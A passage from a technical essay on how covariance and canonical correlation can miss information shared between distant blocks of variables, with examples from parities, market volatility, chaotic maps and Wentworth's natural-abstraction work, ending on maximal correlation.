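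Measuring the information shared by pairs of tokens can also mislead about how much long blocks share. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text in which every token repeats the first. Any two tokens share all their information at any distance, yet the two halves of a long text share no more than two single tokens do. Chen and colleagues also constructed two families of Gaussian sequences in which pairwise information declines with distance in the same way. The information shared by the two halves grows as a power of the sequence's length in one family, but only as the logarithm of the length in the other.

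Chen and colleagues then used a large language model to estimate the information that two adjacent halves of real text share. In books and in Wikipedia, this shared information grew as a power of the text's length, over thousands of tokens. A summary of fixed size therefore cannot hold everything that a long text implies about its continuation, and they prove that a model's memory must grow at least as fast as the shared information. In the linear model with a fixed hidden state, the information shared by past and future instead levels off as the record grows. Because the estimates are for adjacent halves, they do not rule out a short summary for two passages with a long gap between them.

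### Distant positions inside a language model

Two studies from November 2026 examine covariances between positions inside language models. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* computes a table for each prompt and layer, containing the covariances between the activation vectors at every pair of positions. It takes these covariances across the hidden units within one prompt, whereas a test of abstractability would take them across many texts. From the spectra of these tables, the study infers that models compress their representation of a multiple-choice question in the middle layers and compare the options later.

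Cagnetta and Acevedo average over many texts. They standardise the activations φ so that each has mean zero and the expected squared length is one, then measure

$$c(\tau) = E\big[\phi_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi_T\big]$$

for positions τ tokens apart. This is the trace of the cross-covariance matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. In five language models, the total over all distances grew with depth, so activations in deeper layers stay similar for longer. The features that sparse autoencoders found in those layers also stayed active for more tokens in a row. Removing a single persistent feature lowered the correlation by 3% to 13%, and removing an active but short-lived one lowered it by less than 1%. Removing every active feature lowered it by 44% to 68%. Part of the correlation at long distances comes from the average activation of each text, which works rather like a topic. After Cagnetta and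 Acevedo subtracted that average, the growth with depth levelled off about halfway through the networks.

They also trained a small transformer on artificial sentences generated from a known tree of hidden variables, where each variable governs a fixed stretch of the sentence. The correlation fell in steps where those stretches end, and the persistence of the relevant variables accounted for 55% to 95% of the correlation. This is stronger evidence than the results on real text, because the hidden variables are known rather than inferred.

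The trace misses anything that the model encodes in a different direction at each position. If two-dimensional activations rotate by 90 degrees from one position to the next, the trace is zero, even though each vector determines the other and both canonical correlations are 1. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest comparing their measure with the full cross-covariance matrix to see how much it misses. The singular values of the whitened matrix would also show how many dimensions distant positions share, which the trace cannot show.

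## Shared information with zero correlation

Two blocks can share information even when every covariance between them is zero. We call this zero-correlation redundancy. The canonical correlations are also zero, so linear methods give a rank of zero and the message of the Gaussian information bottleneck is empty at every β. Zero-correlation redundancy cannot occur between two single bits, which are independent whenever their covariance is zero, but it can occur between blocks of two bits each.

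### A shared parity

Let B, X₁ and Y₁ be independent fair coin flips, with heads as +1 and tails as −1, and let

$$X_2 = B X_1, \qquad Y_2 = B Y_1$$

Multiplying the two bits in either block gives B, so $X_1X_2 = Y_1Y_2 = B$. Such a product is called a parity, because it is +1 when the number of tails is even. The cross-covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_{xy} = \begin{pmatrix} E[X_1Y_1] & E[B X_1Y_1] \\ E[B X_1Y_1] & E[B^2 X_1Y_1] \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

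since every entry contains the factor $E[X_1]E[Y_1]$, which is zero. Yet X and Y share one bit. X has four equally likely values, which is two bits of uncertainty, and anyone who knows Y also knows B, which leaves only two values.

The joint distribution shows where this bit is:

$$P(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{16}\big(1 + x_1x_2\,y_1y_2\big)$$

Huang and colleagues describe a general decomposition in which each term after the 1 is a function of x times a function of y, multiplied by their correlation. This case has only one such term, with a correlation of 1, so the feature that reveals the shared bit is the product of the two bits in a block.

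Testing one variable from X against one from Y detects no dependence, even with a nonlinear measure such as mutual information, because any three of the four variables are independent. If each block has k bits and their product is B in both blocks, any 2k − 1 of the 2k variables are independent, but the blocks still share exactly one bit of information.

O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, show that every function of k bits is a unique weighted sum of products of subsets of the bits, and that different products are uncorrelated with each other. In the k-bit example, Y helps to predict only the product of all k bits. A function of X is therefore predictable from Y only if it gives some weight to that full product. Linear functions give it none, and neither does any polynomial of degree below k. The majority vote of three bits does:

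$$\mathrm{Maj}(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3$$

Its correlation with B is −0.5, so it reveals part of the shared bit.

Linear methods can miss nearly all the shared information even when the coins are biased. In the two-bit example, if X₁ and Y₁ come up heads 65% of the time, X₂ and Y₂ have a correlation of 0.09. The Gaussian formula gives 0.006 bits for this correlation, but the blocks still share one bit.

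### A shared sign

The same construction works for continuous variables. Let U and W be independent and symmetric about zero, for example Gaussian, and let

$$X = (U,\; BU), \qquad Y = (W,\; BW)$$

where B is again an independent fair ±1 bit. Every covariance between the blocks is zero because each contains the factor $E[U]E[W]$. The sign of $X_1X_2 = BU^2$ is B, and so is the sign of $Y_1Y_2$. Once B is known, the blocks are independent, so they share exactly one bit, and the feature that reveals it is the relative sign of the two variables in a block.

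Magnets are a physical example. In some materials the magnetic poles of neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way, and in others they tend to point opposite ways. Suppose a sample is equally likely to be of either type and is large enough that the directions in distant patches are unrelated. Knowing whether two neighbouring atoms in one patch point the same way then helps to predict whether two neighbours in a distant patch do, but not which way either of them points.

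Shared information is easier to find when the blocks share a magnitude but have independent signs. Let A be 1 or 3 with equal probability, and let X = SA and Y = TA, where S and T are independent fair signs. The covariance is $E[S]\,E[T]\,E[A^2] = 0$, and the blocks again share one bit. But |X| and |Y| have a correlation of 1, so transforming each variable separately is enough to find the shared bit. Separate transformations fail in the relative-sign example because $U^2$ and $W^2$ are independent, so one has to combine two variables from the same block.

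### A shared variance

The wind at two distant weather stations fluctuates widely on a stormy day and barely on a calm one, but individual gusts at one station are unrelated to those at the other. To model this, let V be 1 or 9 with equal probability and, given V, let all the entries of blocks X and Y be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance V. Every entry of X has zero covariance with every entry of Y, because each is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the value of the other.

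The squares of the entries are correlated. Given V, a squared entry has mean V and variance $2V^2$. V itself has mean 5 and variance 16, and the mean of $V^2$ is 41. If one averages n squares in each block, the two averages have covariance 16 and each has variance 16 + 82/n, so

$$\mathrm{Corr} = \frac{16}{16 + 82/n}$$

| Squares averaged in each block | Correlation between the averages |
|---|---|
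| 1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 |

Two entries, one from each block, share only about 0.07 bits. For such a pair, the probability that V is 9 given the entry is a better feature than the entry's square, because it levels off for large values, while a few very large values dominate the squares. The correlation between the two blocks' probabilities is 0.31. With 100 entries per block, either feature works well. The average square is then about 1 or about 9, and guessing V from it would be wrong less than once in a trillion tries, so the blocks share almost exactly one bit.

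In the parity and sign examples, B is a natural latent because the blocks are independent given B and each block alone determines B. V nearly meets these two conditions when each block has 100 entries. A covariance test can therefore miss the kind of variable that researchers studying natural abstraction look for.

A low rank also does not guarantee a short summary. If each block consists of 50 pairs of bits and each pair has its own shared parity, the blocks share 50 bits but the rank is still zero. Wentworth's simulated network avoids this problem because its variables are jointly Gaussian, but a nonlinear system may not.

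### When the Gaussian formula is too low or too high

In these examples the Gaussian formula for mutual information gives zero when the true value is one bit. If at least one block is Gaussian, the formula can underestimate the mutual information but never overestimate it. Bowsher and Voliotis (2014) prove this for blocks of any size in *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error*, and note that the result for two single variables was already known.

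A short argument shows why. Let $\hat X$ be the best linear prediction of X from Y, and write h for entropy. Then

$$h(X\mid Y) = h(X-\hat X\mid Y) \;\le\; h(X-\hat X) \;\le\; \tfrac12\log_2\det\big(2\pi e\,\Sigma_{x|y}\big)$$

The first inequality holds because ignoring Y cannot reduce uncertainty, and the second because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariances. If X is Gaussian, its own entropy is $\tfrac12\log_2\det(2\pi e\,\Sigma_{xx})$. Mutual information is $h(X) - h(X\mid Y)$, so it is at least

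$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\det\Sigma_{xx}}{\det\Sigma_{x|y}} = -\tfrac12\sum_i\log_2(1-\rho_i^2)$$

For example, let X be a Gaussian variable and Y its sign. They share one bit of information. Their correlation is 0.80, for which the formula gives only 0.73 bits.

If neither block is Gaussian, the true entropy of X is lower than this argument requires, and the formula can overestimate the shared information. In the extreme case, two identical fair coin flips share one bit, but the formula gives infinity because their correlation is 1.

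*Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) corrects an earlier published claim that covariances always set a lower bound on mutual information. Its counterexample is a pair of variables that almost always take the same fixed values but occasionally scatter around another point. Suppose two sensors both read exactly 1 except when their shared power supply fails, which happens 1% of the time. Both readings then fall to about zero, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation is 0.99, so the claimed lower bound would be 2.8 bits. But the readings share only information about whether the power has failed, which amounts to 0.08 bits. Foster and Grassberger consider such cases unlikely in practice, except when data contain outliers.

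| Case | Correlation | Gaussian formula (bits) | True value (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks with a shared parity | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A Gaussian variable and its sign | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1 |
| A coin flip and a record that is wrong a tenth of the time | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Averages of 100 squares with a shared variance | 0.95 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Two sensors with a shared power supply | 0.99 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
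| Two identical fair coin flips | 1 | Infinite | 1 |

Even with the right nonlinear feature, putting its correlation into the Gaussian formula can overestimate the shared information. The averages of squares, for example, fall into two clusters, so they are far from Gaussian, and the formula gives 1.7 bits when only one bit is shared.

A possible remedy is to transform the variables first, since stretching or squeezing a variable's scale does not change the mutual information. Foster and Grassberger recommend replacing each value with its rank, which makes the distribution uniform, and calculate the lower bound for that case. A rank correlation of 0.9 guarantees about 1.1 bits, slightly less than the 1.2 bits that the Gaussian formula gives for the same correlation.

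This remedy is for pairs of single variables. For whole blocks, the lower bound is guaranteed only if all the variables in one block are jointly Gaussian, and making each variable Gaussian is not enough. For example, if U is Gaussian, both variables in the block (U, BU) are Gaussian, but their values always lie on one of two diagonal lines. Let U have variance 1, and let Y be a copy of this block with independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 added to each variable. The formula gives 6.7 bits, but the true value is at most 4.8, made up of 3.8 bits for the position along the line and at most one for which line it is.

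### Images, markets and genes

Shared variance is common in photographs. A wavelet coefficient measures how strongly a small area of an image resembles an edge or stripe of a particular size and orientation. Its sign depends on whether the edge runs from light to dark or from dark to light. *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images* (Wainwright and Simoncelli, 1999) showed that the variances of these coefficients depend on one another, a dependence that models based on covariances do not capture. The paper modelled each coefficient as a Gaussian variable multiplied by a hidden scale. Grass, for example, makes many coefficients large, while clear sky makes nearly all of them small.

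*Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) describes the "bow tie" shape that appears when one plots the responses of two such filters against each other. The responses are uncorrelated, but the spread of one grows with the size of the other.

This dependence is easy to overlook. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) found that covariances between wavelet coefficients were, by its measure, about a hundred-thousandth of the variances, and concluded that its tests gave no evidence against independence. But those tests use only covariances, so they would not detect a shared scale.

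A single scale factor does not usually apply to a whole photograph. Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan, in *Assignment of Multiplicative Mixtures in Natural Images*, treat working out which filter responses have a common factor as a problem in its own right. If a factor covers only one patch of grass, the information is shared within that patch, not between opposite corners of the picture. The image studies are therefore better evidence that zero-correlation redundancy exists than that it extends over long distances.

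Financial markets provide evidence over long stretches of time. The return on an asset is its relative change in price over a fixed period. In 2001 the mathematician Rama Cont drew up a widely used list of regularities in returns. The first, as quoted in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023), is that correlations between successive returns are often insignificant, except over periods of up to about 20 minutes. Yet large moves in either direction tend to follow other large moves, a pattern called volatility clustering. *Stylized Facts and Agent-Based Modeling* (2019) shows both patterns in daily returns on the German DAX index, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) concludes that returns are uncorrelated but not independent.

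*International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy, 2025) tests these patterns on prices of commodities, bonds, currencies and stock indices, some going back to 1871. Correlations between returns quickly became indistinguishable from zero in every group except cryptocurrencies. Correlations between absolute returns fell slowly, roughly as the lag to the power −0.38 in monthly data, −0.45 in daily data and −0.33 in minute-by-minute data. With an exponent of −0.33, a tenfold increase in the lag roughly halves the correlation.

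The exponents are less reliable than the general pattern. Safari and colleagues fitted a curve with no free multiplier, so the curve must equal 1 at a lag of one step. If the real correlation at that lag is much lower, the fitted exponent partly reflects the size of the correlation, not only how fast it falls.

*Scaling and shape of financial returns distributions* (2025) explains several of these regularities with a model very close to the variance example. In the model, volatility varies randomly over time, and returns are independent given the volatility. If volatility switched between two levels as V does, and each block were a month of 21 daily returns, the average squared returns in two months with the same volatility would have a correlation of 0.80, but the returns would be uncorrelated.

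The zero correlation in markets is probably not a coincidence. The usual explanation is that traders exploit any predictable direction in prices until it disappears. A trader who knows only that next month will be turbulent still does not know whether to buy or sell the asset, so the size of price changes can stay predictable even when their direction is not.

Some biological data also contain dependence that correlations miss. Foster and Grassberger compared the activity of the cancer gene BCL6 with that of 12,599 other genes in human immune cells under 336 conditions. Most pairs shared more information than the minimum implied by their rank correlation. Two genes had rank correlations with BCL6 between −0.1 and 0.1 but shared over 0.4 bits with it, apparently because the data mixed two populations of cells with very different properties. The exact figures are uncertain because these two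 pairs were the most extreme of thousands and the estimates of mutual information were imperfect, with some other pairs falling below the minimum. However, the plots of both pairs show strong dependence.

### Long parities and noise

None of these data sets contains a long parity like the k-bit example, and noise is a reason to expect few of them in nature. If each bit in a block flips independently with a probability of 5%, each noisy bit has a correlation of 0.9 with its original value. Since the flips are independent, these correlations multiply, and a parity of ten bits has a correlation of $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ with its true value. O'Donnell (2021) gives the general rule that if the correlation for one bit is ρ, noise multiplies the weight on each product of k bits by $\rho^k$.

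For two fair bits with correlation r, the mutual information is

$$I = 1 - H\Big(\frac{1+r}{2}\Big)$$

where H(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information* (2013) derives this expression as a lower bound for pairs of two-valued variables and shows that it is exact for fair ones. It gives the following results for flips of 5%:

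| Bits in the parity | Correlation with the true parity | Information about the true parity (bits) | Correlation between blocks if both are noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |

Noise corrupts a parity more often as bits are added to it, whereas a majority vote over copies of one bit becomes more reliable with more copies. At the same noise level, the parity of ten bits is wrong about a third of the time, and the majority vote of eleven copies is wrong about six times in a million.

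O'Donnell poses a related problem in which a source sends the same string of random bits to two people over noisy channels. Without communicating, each must output one bit that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and they want to agree as often as possible. Their best strategy is for both to output the same single bit of the string. If each channel flips each bit with probability 5%, they then agree 90% of the time, compared with 56% if both output the parity of the same ten bits. But the bits of the string are independent, so the string has no redundancy that a better strategy could exploit.

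Most functions lie between these extremes. *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (2020) gives the correlation between a function's values on two strings whose bits have correlation ρ:

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho[f] = \sum_S \rho^{|S|}\,\hat f(S)^2$$

Here $\hat f(S)$ is the weight on the product of the bits in the subset S, and |S| is the number of bits in S. For the majority of three bits, the formula gives $0.75\rho + 0.25\rho^3$, which is 0.86 at ρ = 0.9. For the parity of three bits, it gives 0.73 at the same ρ.

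Even natural-looking functions can be fragile. *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) gives the example of bond percolation, in which each link in a grid is randomly open or closed and the function indicates whether a path of open links crosses the grid. On a large grid at the critical density, changing a small fraction of the links makes the new answer almost unpredictable from the old one. The same survey includes a theorem that, among functions in which no single bit has much influence, majority votes are essentially the most stable.

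These results count against long parities, but not against zero-correlation redundancy in general. Error-correcting codes combine many parities to protect data on disks and in radio signals from noise. For example, one code records the product of every non-empty subset of ten random ±1 bits, 1,023 values in all. If X contains the 512 products that include the first bit and Y contains the other 511, their cross-covariance is zero because any two different products are uncorrelated. Yet X and Y each determine the nine bits after the first, so they share nine bits of information.

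Noise hardly affects this information. Multiplying two products in X that differ only in whether they include the second bit recovers that bit, and X contains 256 separate pairs of this kind. If 5% of the recorded values flip at random, the product of each pair has a correlation of 0.81 with the second bit, but the average over all 256 pairs has a correlation above 0.99. O'Donnell and Tan prove that if a fraction ε of such a table is wrong, whether or not the errors are random, multiplying two suitably chosen random entries recovers any given entry with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε.

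In both this code and the variance example, the quantity that survives is an average over many simple features, each involving a square or a product of two variables. Quantities like these are the most plausible place to look for zero-correlation redundancy between distant parts of a physical system. One example is the energy of a vibrating solid, which is a sum of squares and products of the atoms' velocities and displacements.

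## Chaos and conserved quantities

Wentworth gave up his linear approach within six months because linear approximations can't show which information chaos destroys. He later came to regard conserved quantities as the main thing that distant parts of a system share. The total energy of an isolated gas, for example, stays the same however its molecules move, so it remains predictable long after most other details have become unpredictable.

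### Why local linear approximation fails

Wentworth's introductory example of chaos is a frictionless billiard table. Suppose balls 6 cm across stand in a line with their centres 66 cm apart, and a player hits the first one at slightly the wrong angle. Each collision multiplies the angular error by about ten, so an error of a billionth of a degree grows to one degree in nine collisions. Nobody can measure the first angle precisely enough to predict where the balls will be much later. Their total energy remains predictable because collisions do not change it.

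Wentworth had planned to study nonlinear systems like this using the linear approximation around each state, which describes how small changes now affect the state a moment later. He hoped to calculate something like a Lyapunov exponent from it and deduce which information survives.

But two systems can amplify small errors at the same rate and differ in whether information survives. One rule for updating a number y doubles it, and another doubles it and keeps only the fractional part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. The two rules have the same linear approximation everywhere except at 0.5, where the second one jumps. A colony of 1,000 bacteria that doubles every hour follows the first rule. If the initial count is uncertain by 1%, the count ten hours later is about a million and still uncertain by 1%. Under the second rule, an uncertainty of 0.001 grows in ten steps to cover the whole range from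 0 to 1, so the initial measurement no longer helps predict y.

Wentworth's general argument, which he called a hand-wavy intuition, runs as follows:

1. The path of a chaotic system through its possible states eventually returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, but never exactly to it.
2. A linear approximation describes the paths only inside a small region around one state.
3. Each path leaves that region and comes back by a long loop outside it.
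4. The loop determines where the path re-enters, and so whether knowledge of the first visit helps to predict the second.
5. The approximation contains nothing about the loop. It shows how fast paths separate inside the region, but not which information chaos will destroy.

Near any state where the system is moving, a standard theorem about differential equations lets one choose coordinates in which all paths are parallel straight lines. If n numbers describe the state, n − 1 of the new coordinates stay constant along each line. A gas of 1,000 molecules, with three position and three velocity coordinates each, therefore has 5,999 quantities that look conserved near that state. But a path can return along a different line, and a truly conserved quantity must have the same value on both lines. In a chaotic gas, repeated returns rule out nearly every candidate except energy.

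Multiplying the linear approximations along the whole path does not distinguish the two doubling rules either. After n steps the product is $2^n$ under both, although only one of them destroys information.

### Exact relationships that covariances miss

Chaotic systems also cause trouble for covariances calculated from the full distribution, with no local approximation. The logistic map is a chaotic rule for numbers between 0 and 1:

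$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$$

The logistic map $x \mapsto 4x(1-x)$ takes 0.2 to 0.64, then 0.92, then 0.29. Over a long run the values have the density $1/\big(\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}\big)$, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/8. Zanette and Samengo (2024), in *The Emergence of the Normal Distribution in Deterministic Chaotic Maps*, calculate that the covariance between values one or more steps apart is exactly zero.

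Symmetry gives a short proof. The values x and 1 − x are equally likely and have the same successor, as 0.2 and 0.8 both lead to 0.64. Any later value is therefore as likely to follow a value above 1/2 as one equally far below it, and the two contributions to the covariance cancel. Yet each value determines the next, since the rule is the same as

$$x_{t+1} = 1 - 4\big(x_t - \tfrac12\big)^2$$

The squared distance from 1/2 thus has a correlation of −1 with the next value.

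Zanette and Samengo also study the rule that doubles a number $y$ and keeps only the fractional part. The correlation is 0.5 after one step and halves with each further step. Setting $x = \sin^2(\pi y)$ turns this rule into the logistic map, so the choice of which variable to record partly determines whether a linear test detects the dependence.

A nonlinear measure can detect the dependence in both cases, but only over a limited range. *On a comparative study between dependence scales determined by linear and non-linear measures* (2008) applies one to a rescaled logistic map and finds, by comparison with shuffled data, that values become effectively independent once they are 15 steps apart. In principle each value determines all later ones, but errors roughly double at every step, so any real measurement soon becomes useless for predicting them.

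A random rotation, by contrast, can preserve a quantity at any distance. Let Y = RX, where R is an unknown rotation and every rotation is equally likely. If X is (3, 4), then Y may be anywhere on the circle of radius 5. The average of Y is zero whatever X is, so the cross-covariance is zero:

$$E[XY^\top] = E[XX^\top]\,E[R^\top] = 0$$

But the squared length of Y always equals the squared length of X. If that length varies from case to case, the blocks share it exactly, and they share nothing else because the direction of Y is random. The length is therefore a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if some function of X always equals some function of Y and the blocks are independent once that common value is known.

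The velocities in a gas behave in much the same way. For 1,000 identical molecules, the velocities form a vector of 3,000 numbers. Collisions scramble the vector's direction but preserve the sum of the squares of those numbers, which is proportional to the kinetic energy.

Unlike energy, momentum is a weighted sum of velocities, so linear methods can find it. Suppose a simulation returns each molecule that leaves one side of the box to the opposite side, so that no wall changes the total momentum. Canonical correlation analysis of the velocities at two distant times would then find three correlations of 1, one for each direction in space. If collisions had scrambled everything except the conserved quantities, it would find no other correlations and would miss the energy.

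In general, linear methods fully detect a conserved quantity only if it is a weighted sum of the recorded variables in both blocks. They detect any other conserved quantity only to the extent that it correlates with such sums. Adding the squared velocities to the variables would make the kinetic energy a weighted sum too, but a researcher would have to know in advance to add them.

### The Telephone Theorem

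Players of the game of Telephone whisper a message down a line. The words usually come out garbled, though the length of the message survives fairly well. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem is about any system that passes information along in this way. Let $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ be nested separators. By the data processing inequality, the information that $M_n$ contains about $M_1$ can only fall as n increases, and it cannot fall below zero. If it starts out finite, it must approach a limit, so the loss at each step must shrink towards zero. That loss is

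$$I(M_1;M_n) - I(M_1;M_{n+1}) = I(M_1;M_n \mid M_{n+1})$$

If the right-hand side is zero, $M_n$ adds nothing to what $M_{n+1}$ reveals about $M_1$. Since $M_n$ is a separator, $M_{n+1}$ never adds anything to $M_n$ either. Both therefore give the same prediction:

$$P(M_1\mid M_n) = P(M_1\mid M_{n+1})$$

This prediction is a function of one layer and also of the next, so it has the same value in both layers. Such quantities contain all the information that survives. For gas in a sealed box, the layers can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, and the surviving quantities are energy, volume and the number of molecules. Jenner and colleagues later turned Wentworth's sketch into a formal proof that these predictions converge.

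The equality need not be exact at any finite step. In an example of Wentworth's, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then two to match each of those, and so on. If each cut has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 mm, no piece matches its parent exactly. But the average length in generation n differs from the original by an error with variance

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots+\tfrac1{2^n} = 1-\tfrac1{2^n}$$

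in square millimetres. If the original length varies with a standard deviation of 10 mm, its correlation with this average never falls below 0.995. Averages of successive generations get closer and closer without ever being equal. Since an average is a weighted sum, canonical correlation analysis would find it.

In the appendix that opens with *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Jenner and colleagues point out that a summary by Wentworth omits this case. Wentworth wrote there that information is perfectly conserved only if some quantities are exactly equal in two parts of the system. A reader could easily conclude that only exact equalities carry information over long distances, but the strings are a counterexample.

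### Objections to the theorem

One reader objected that the theorem is close to a tautology. It combines two facts: the distribution of $M_1$ given $M_n$ contains everything that $M_n$ reveals about $M_1$, and information cannot go on falling forever. The reader suggested that Wentworth really wants to replace that distribution with something like a pressure or a volume, which the theorem provides no way to find. Wentworth writes the surviving quantity as $f_n(M_n)$. According to the appendix, this notation makes it easy to imagine an interpretable concept or a short summary, but the theorem guarantees neither.

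Wentworth defends the theorem mostly on practical grounds. Finding functions that are equal on both sides requires solving equations, which is hard but much more tractable than summing over all the variables in between. The functions also take far less space to store than full distributions. This defence seems fair when an exact equality exists. When the equality is only approximate, as in the string example, somebody still has to decide how large a difference to accept.

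A more damaging objection, from Jenner and colleagues, is that the theorem concerns only infinite distances. A signal that keeps 99% of its correlation at each layer still has a correlation of 0.61 after 50 layers, while one that keeps half has almost none. Both are lost in the infinite limit, so the theorem does not distinguish them.

Wentworth agreed with this criticism entirely. He said that finite approximations had been a major focus of his for the previous couple of months, and later said he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to them. The appendix sketches one attempt, a version of the theorem he had described privately. Its example has a target with 10 bits of entropy and 1,000 variables that may contain information about it. The procedure removes the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about the target.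 The losses add up to at most 10 bits, so at some step the largest possible loss is no more than 0.01 bits. Every remaining variable is then almost redundant, and the conjecture is that interesting abstractions appear at such plateaus. This version applies to finite systems, but a plateau can also occur after all the information has gone.

The essay *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* approaches the same gap by considering a random function that turns a million bits into one. Someone who knows all but 50 of the input bits has less than $10^{-15}$ bits of information about the output. Nearly all functions are this sensitive, and conserved quantities are rare exceptions. The essay leaves open how to treat quantities of intermediate sensitivity, such as a gear's rotation.

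Another reader thought that Wentworth had given up on simpler systems too soon. Many useful systems are not chaotic, and the theorem does not need chaos to explain why information disappears. Wentworth replied that his work on chaos came before the theorem, which covers chaotic systems but is far more general. Uncertainty about the surroundings can be enough to make information disappear. For example, a distant observer who learns only whether two fair coins match, without seeing either coin, learns nothing about the first one. The reply defends the theorem, but it does not show that linear methods would have failed for systems with enough friction to prevent chaos.

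### What Wentworth pursued instead

With linear approximation abandoned, Wentworth turned to the mathematics of statistical mechanics, which already describes chaotic systems with a few conserved quantities. Alongside the Telephone Theorem, he worked on exponential families, distributions of the form

$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

This is the Boltzmann distribution of a gas at a given temperature when energy is the only feature f. He generalised the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem to show that if a short summary captures everything a sparsely connected system reveals about its parameters, most of the system's distribution has this form. He hoped to prove that natural abstractions lead to such distributions, with conserved quantities as the features. The proof was wrong, and in 2023 he told Jenner and colleagues that there was an 80% chance that the claim was false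 too. An attempt to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, basically failed.

Wentworth next tried to define shared information without choosing a sequence of separators. His new method repeatedly picks a variable and redraws it from its distribution given all the others. Any information that survives many redraws must be present in more than one variable. The result still depends on which variables describe the system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either one shows which side both are on, but Jenner and colleagues note that describing the pair by its centre of mass and separation can remove this redundancy. Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours some descriptions over others. Jenner and colleagues were not convinced, since physicists routinely use centres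 of mass.

His work with Lorell on natural latents followed, and one of its main attractions is that it handles approximation well. In an example from their 2025 paper, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails is in the majority in each batch. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The batches are independent given the bias, so for the first majority m

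$$H(m \mid \text{bias}) = H(m \mid \text{bias, second batch}) \le H(m \mid \text{second batch}) \approx 0.06$$

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Anyone who knows the bias can therefore almost always tell which side won the first batch. The bound needs only two batches and no infinite limit.

The theory still has a gap. Wentworth and Lorell distinguish deterministic natural latents, which each block determines, from stochastic ones, which satisfy a looser condition. They believed they had proved that an approximate stochastic latent always implies a deterministic one, which would have made their cleaner theorems apply much more widely, but they later reported a fatal flaw in the proof.

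## Nonlinear versions of canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis can find shared information that covariances miss if it is allowed to use any function of each block instead of only weighted sums. For blocks with finitely many values, a single matrix contains every shared feature and its strength. But this matrix has a row for each possible value of one block, so practical methods must restrict the functions they consider. Some restrictions miss shared information, and loose ones produce strong correlations even when the blocks are unrelated.

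### Maximal correlation

The maximal correlation of two blocks is the largest correlation obtainable between any function of X and any function of Y:

$$R(X;Y) = \max_{f,\,g}\; E[f(X)\,g(Y)]$$

where f and g have mean zero and variance one. Hirschfeld (1935), Gebelein (1941) and Rényi (1959) developed the idea.

R is zero only if the blocks are independent. If they are dependent, there is an event A about X and an event B about Y for which P(A and B) differs from P(A)P(B). Let f be 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise, and define g from B in the same way. The covariance of f and g is P(A and B) − P(A)P(B), which is not zero.

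Kinjo and Ohkubo (2026), in *Maximal correlation and optimal transformations of probability distributions in tensor-train format*, describe the problem as canonical correlation analysis of indicator variables. There is one indicator for each possible value of X, equal to 1 when X takes that value and 0 otherwise. Any function of X is a weighted sum of these indicators, so the linear method now covers all functions. The matrix to decompose is

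$$K(x,y) = \frac{P(x,y)}{\sqrt{P(x)\,P(y)}}$$

Setting $u(x) = \sqrt{P(x)}\,f(x)$ and $v(y) = \sqrt{P(y)}\,g(y)$ turns $E[f(X)g(Y)]$ into $u^\top K v$. The largest singular value of $K$ is always 1 and corresponds to the constant functions. Requiring $f$ and $g$ to have mean zero makes $u$ and $v$ perpendicular to the first pair of singular vectors, so the maximal correlation is the second singular value. *On Perfect Privacy* (2017) credits this result to Witsenhausen.

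We write σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the singular values after the constant one, so σ₁ = R. They give the decomposition of Huang and colleagues that the parity example used earlier:

$$P(y\mid x) = P(y)\Big[1 + \sum_i \sigma_i\, f_i(x)\, g_i(y)\Big]$$

The prediction of Y depends on x only through the features $f_i$ with σᵢ above zero. These features are therefore an exact summary of X, as the canonical variates are for Gaussian blocks.

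The link to the information bottleneck is weaker than in the Gaussian case, where the square of the first canonical correlation is the most prediction a message can provide per bit of memory. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (2013) disproves a published claim that R² is the limit for every distribution. The true limit can be larger, so a message can become worth sending at a β below 1/R².

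### The parity example

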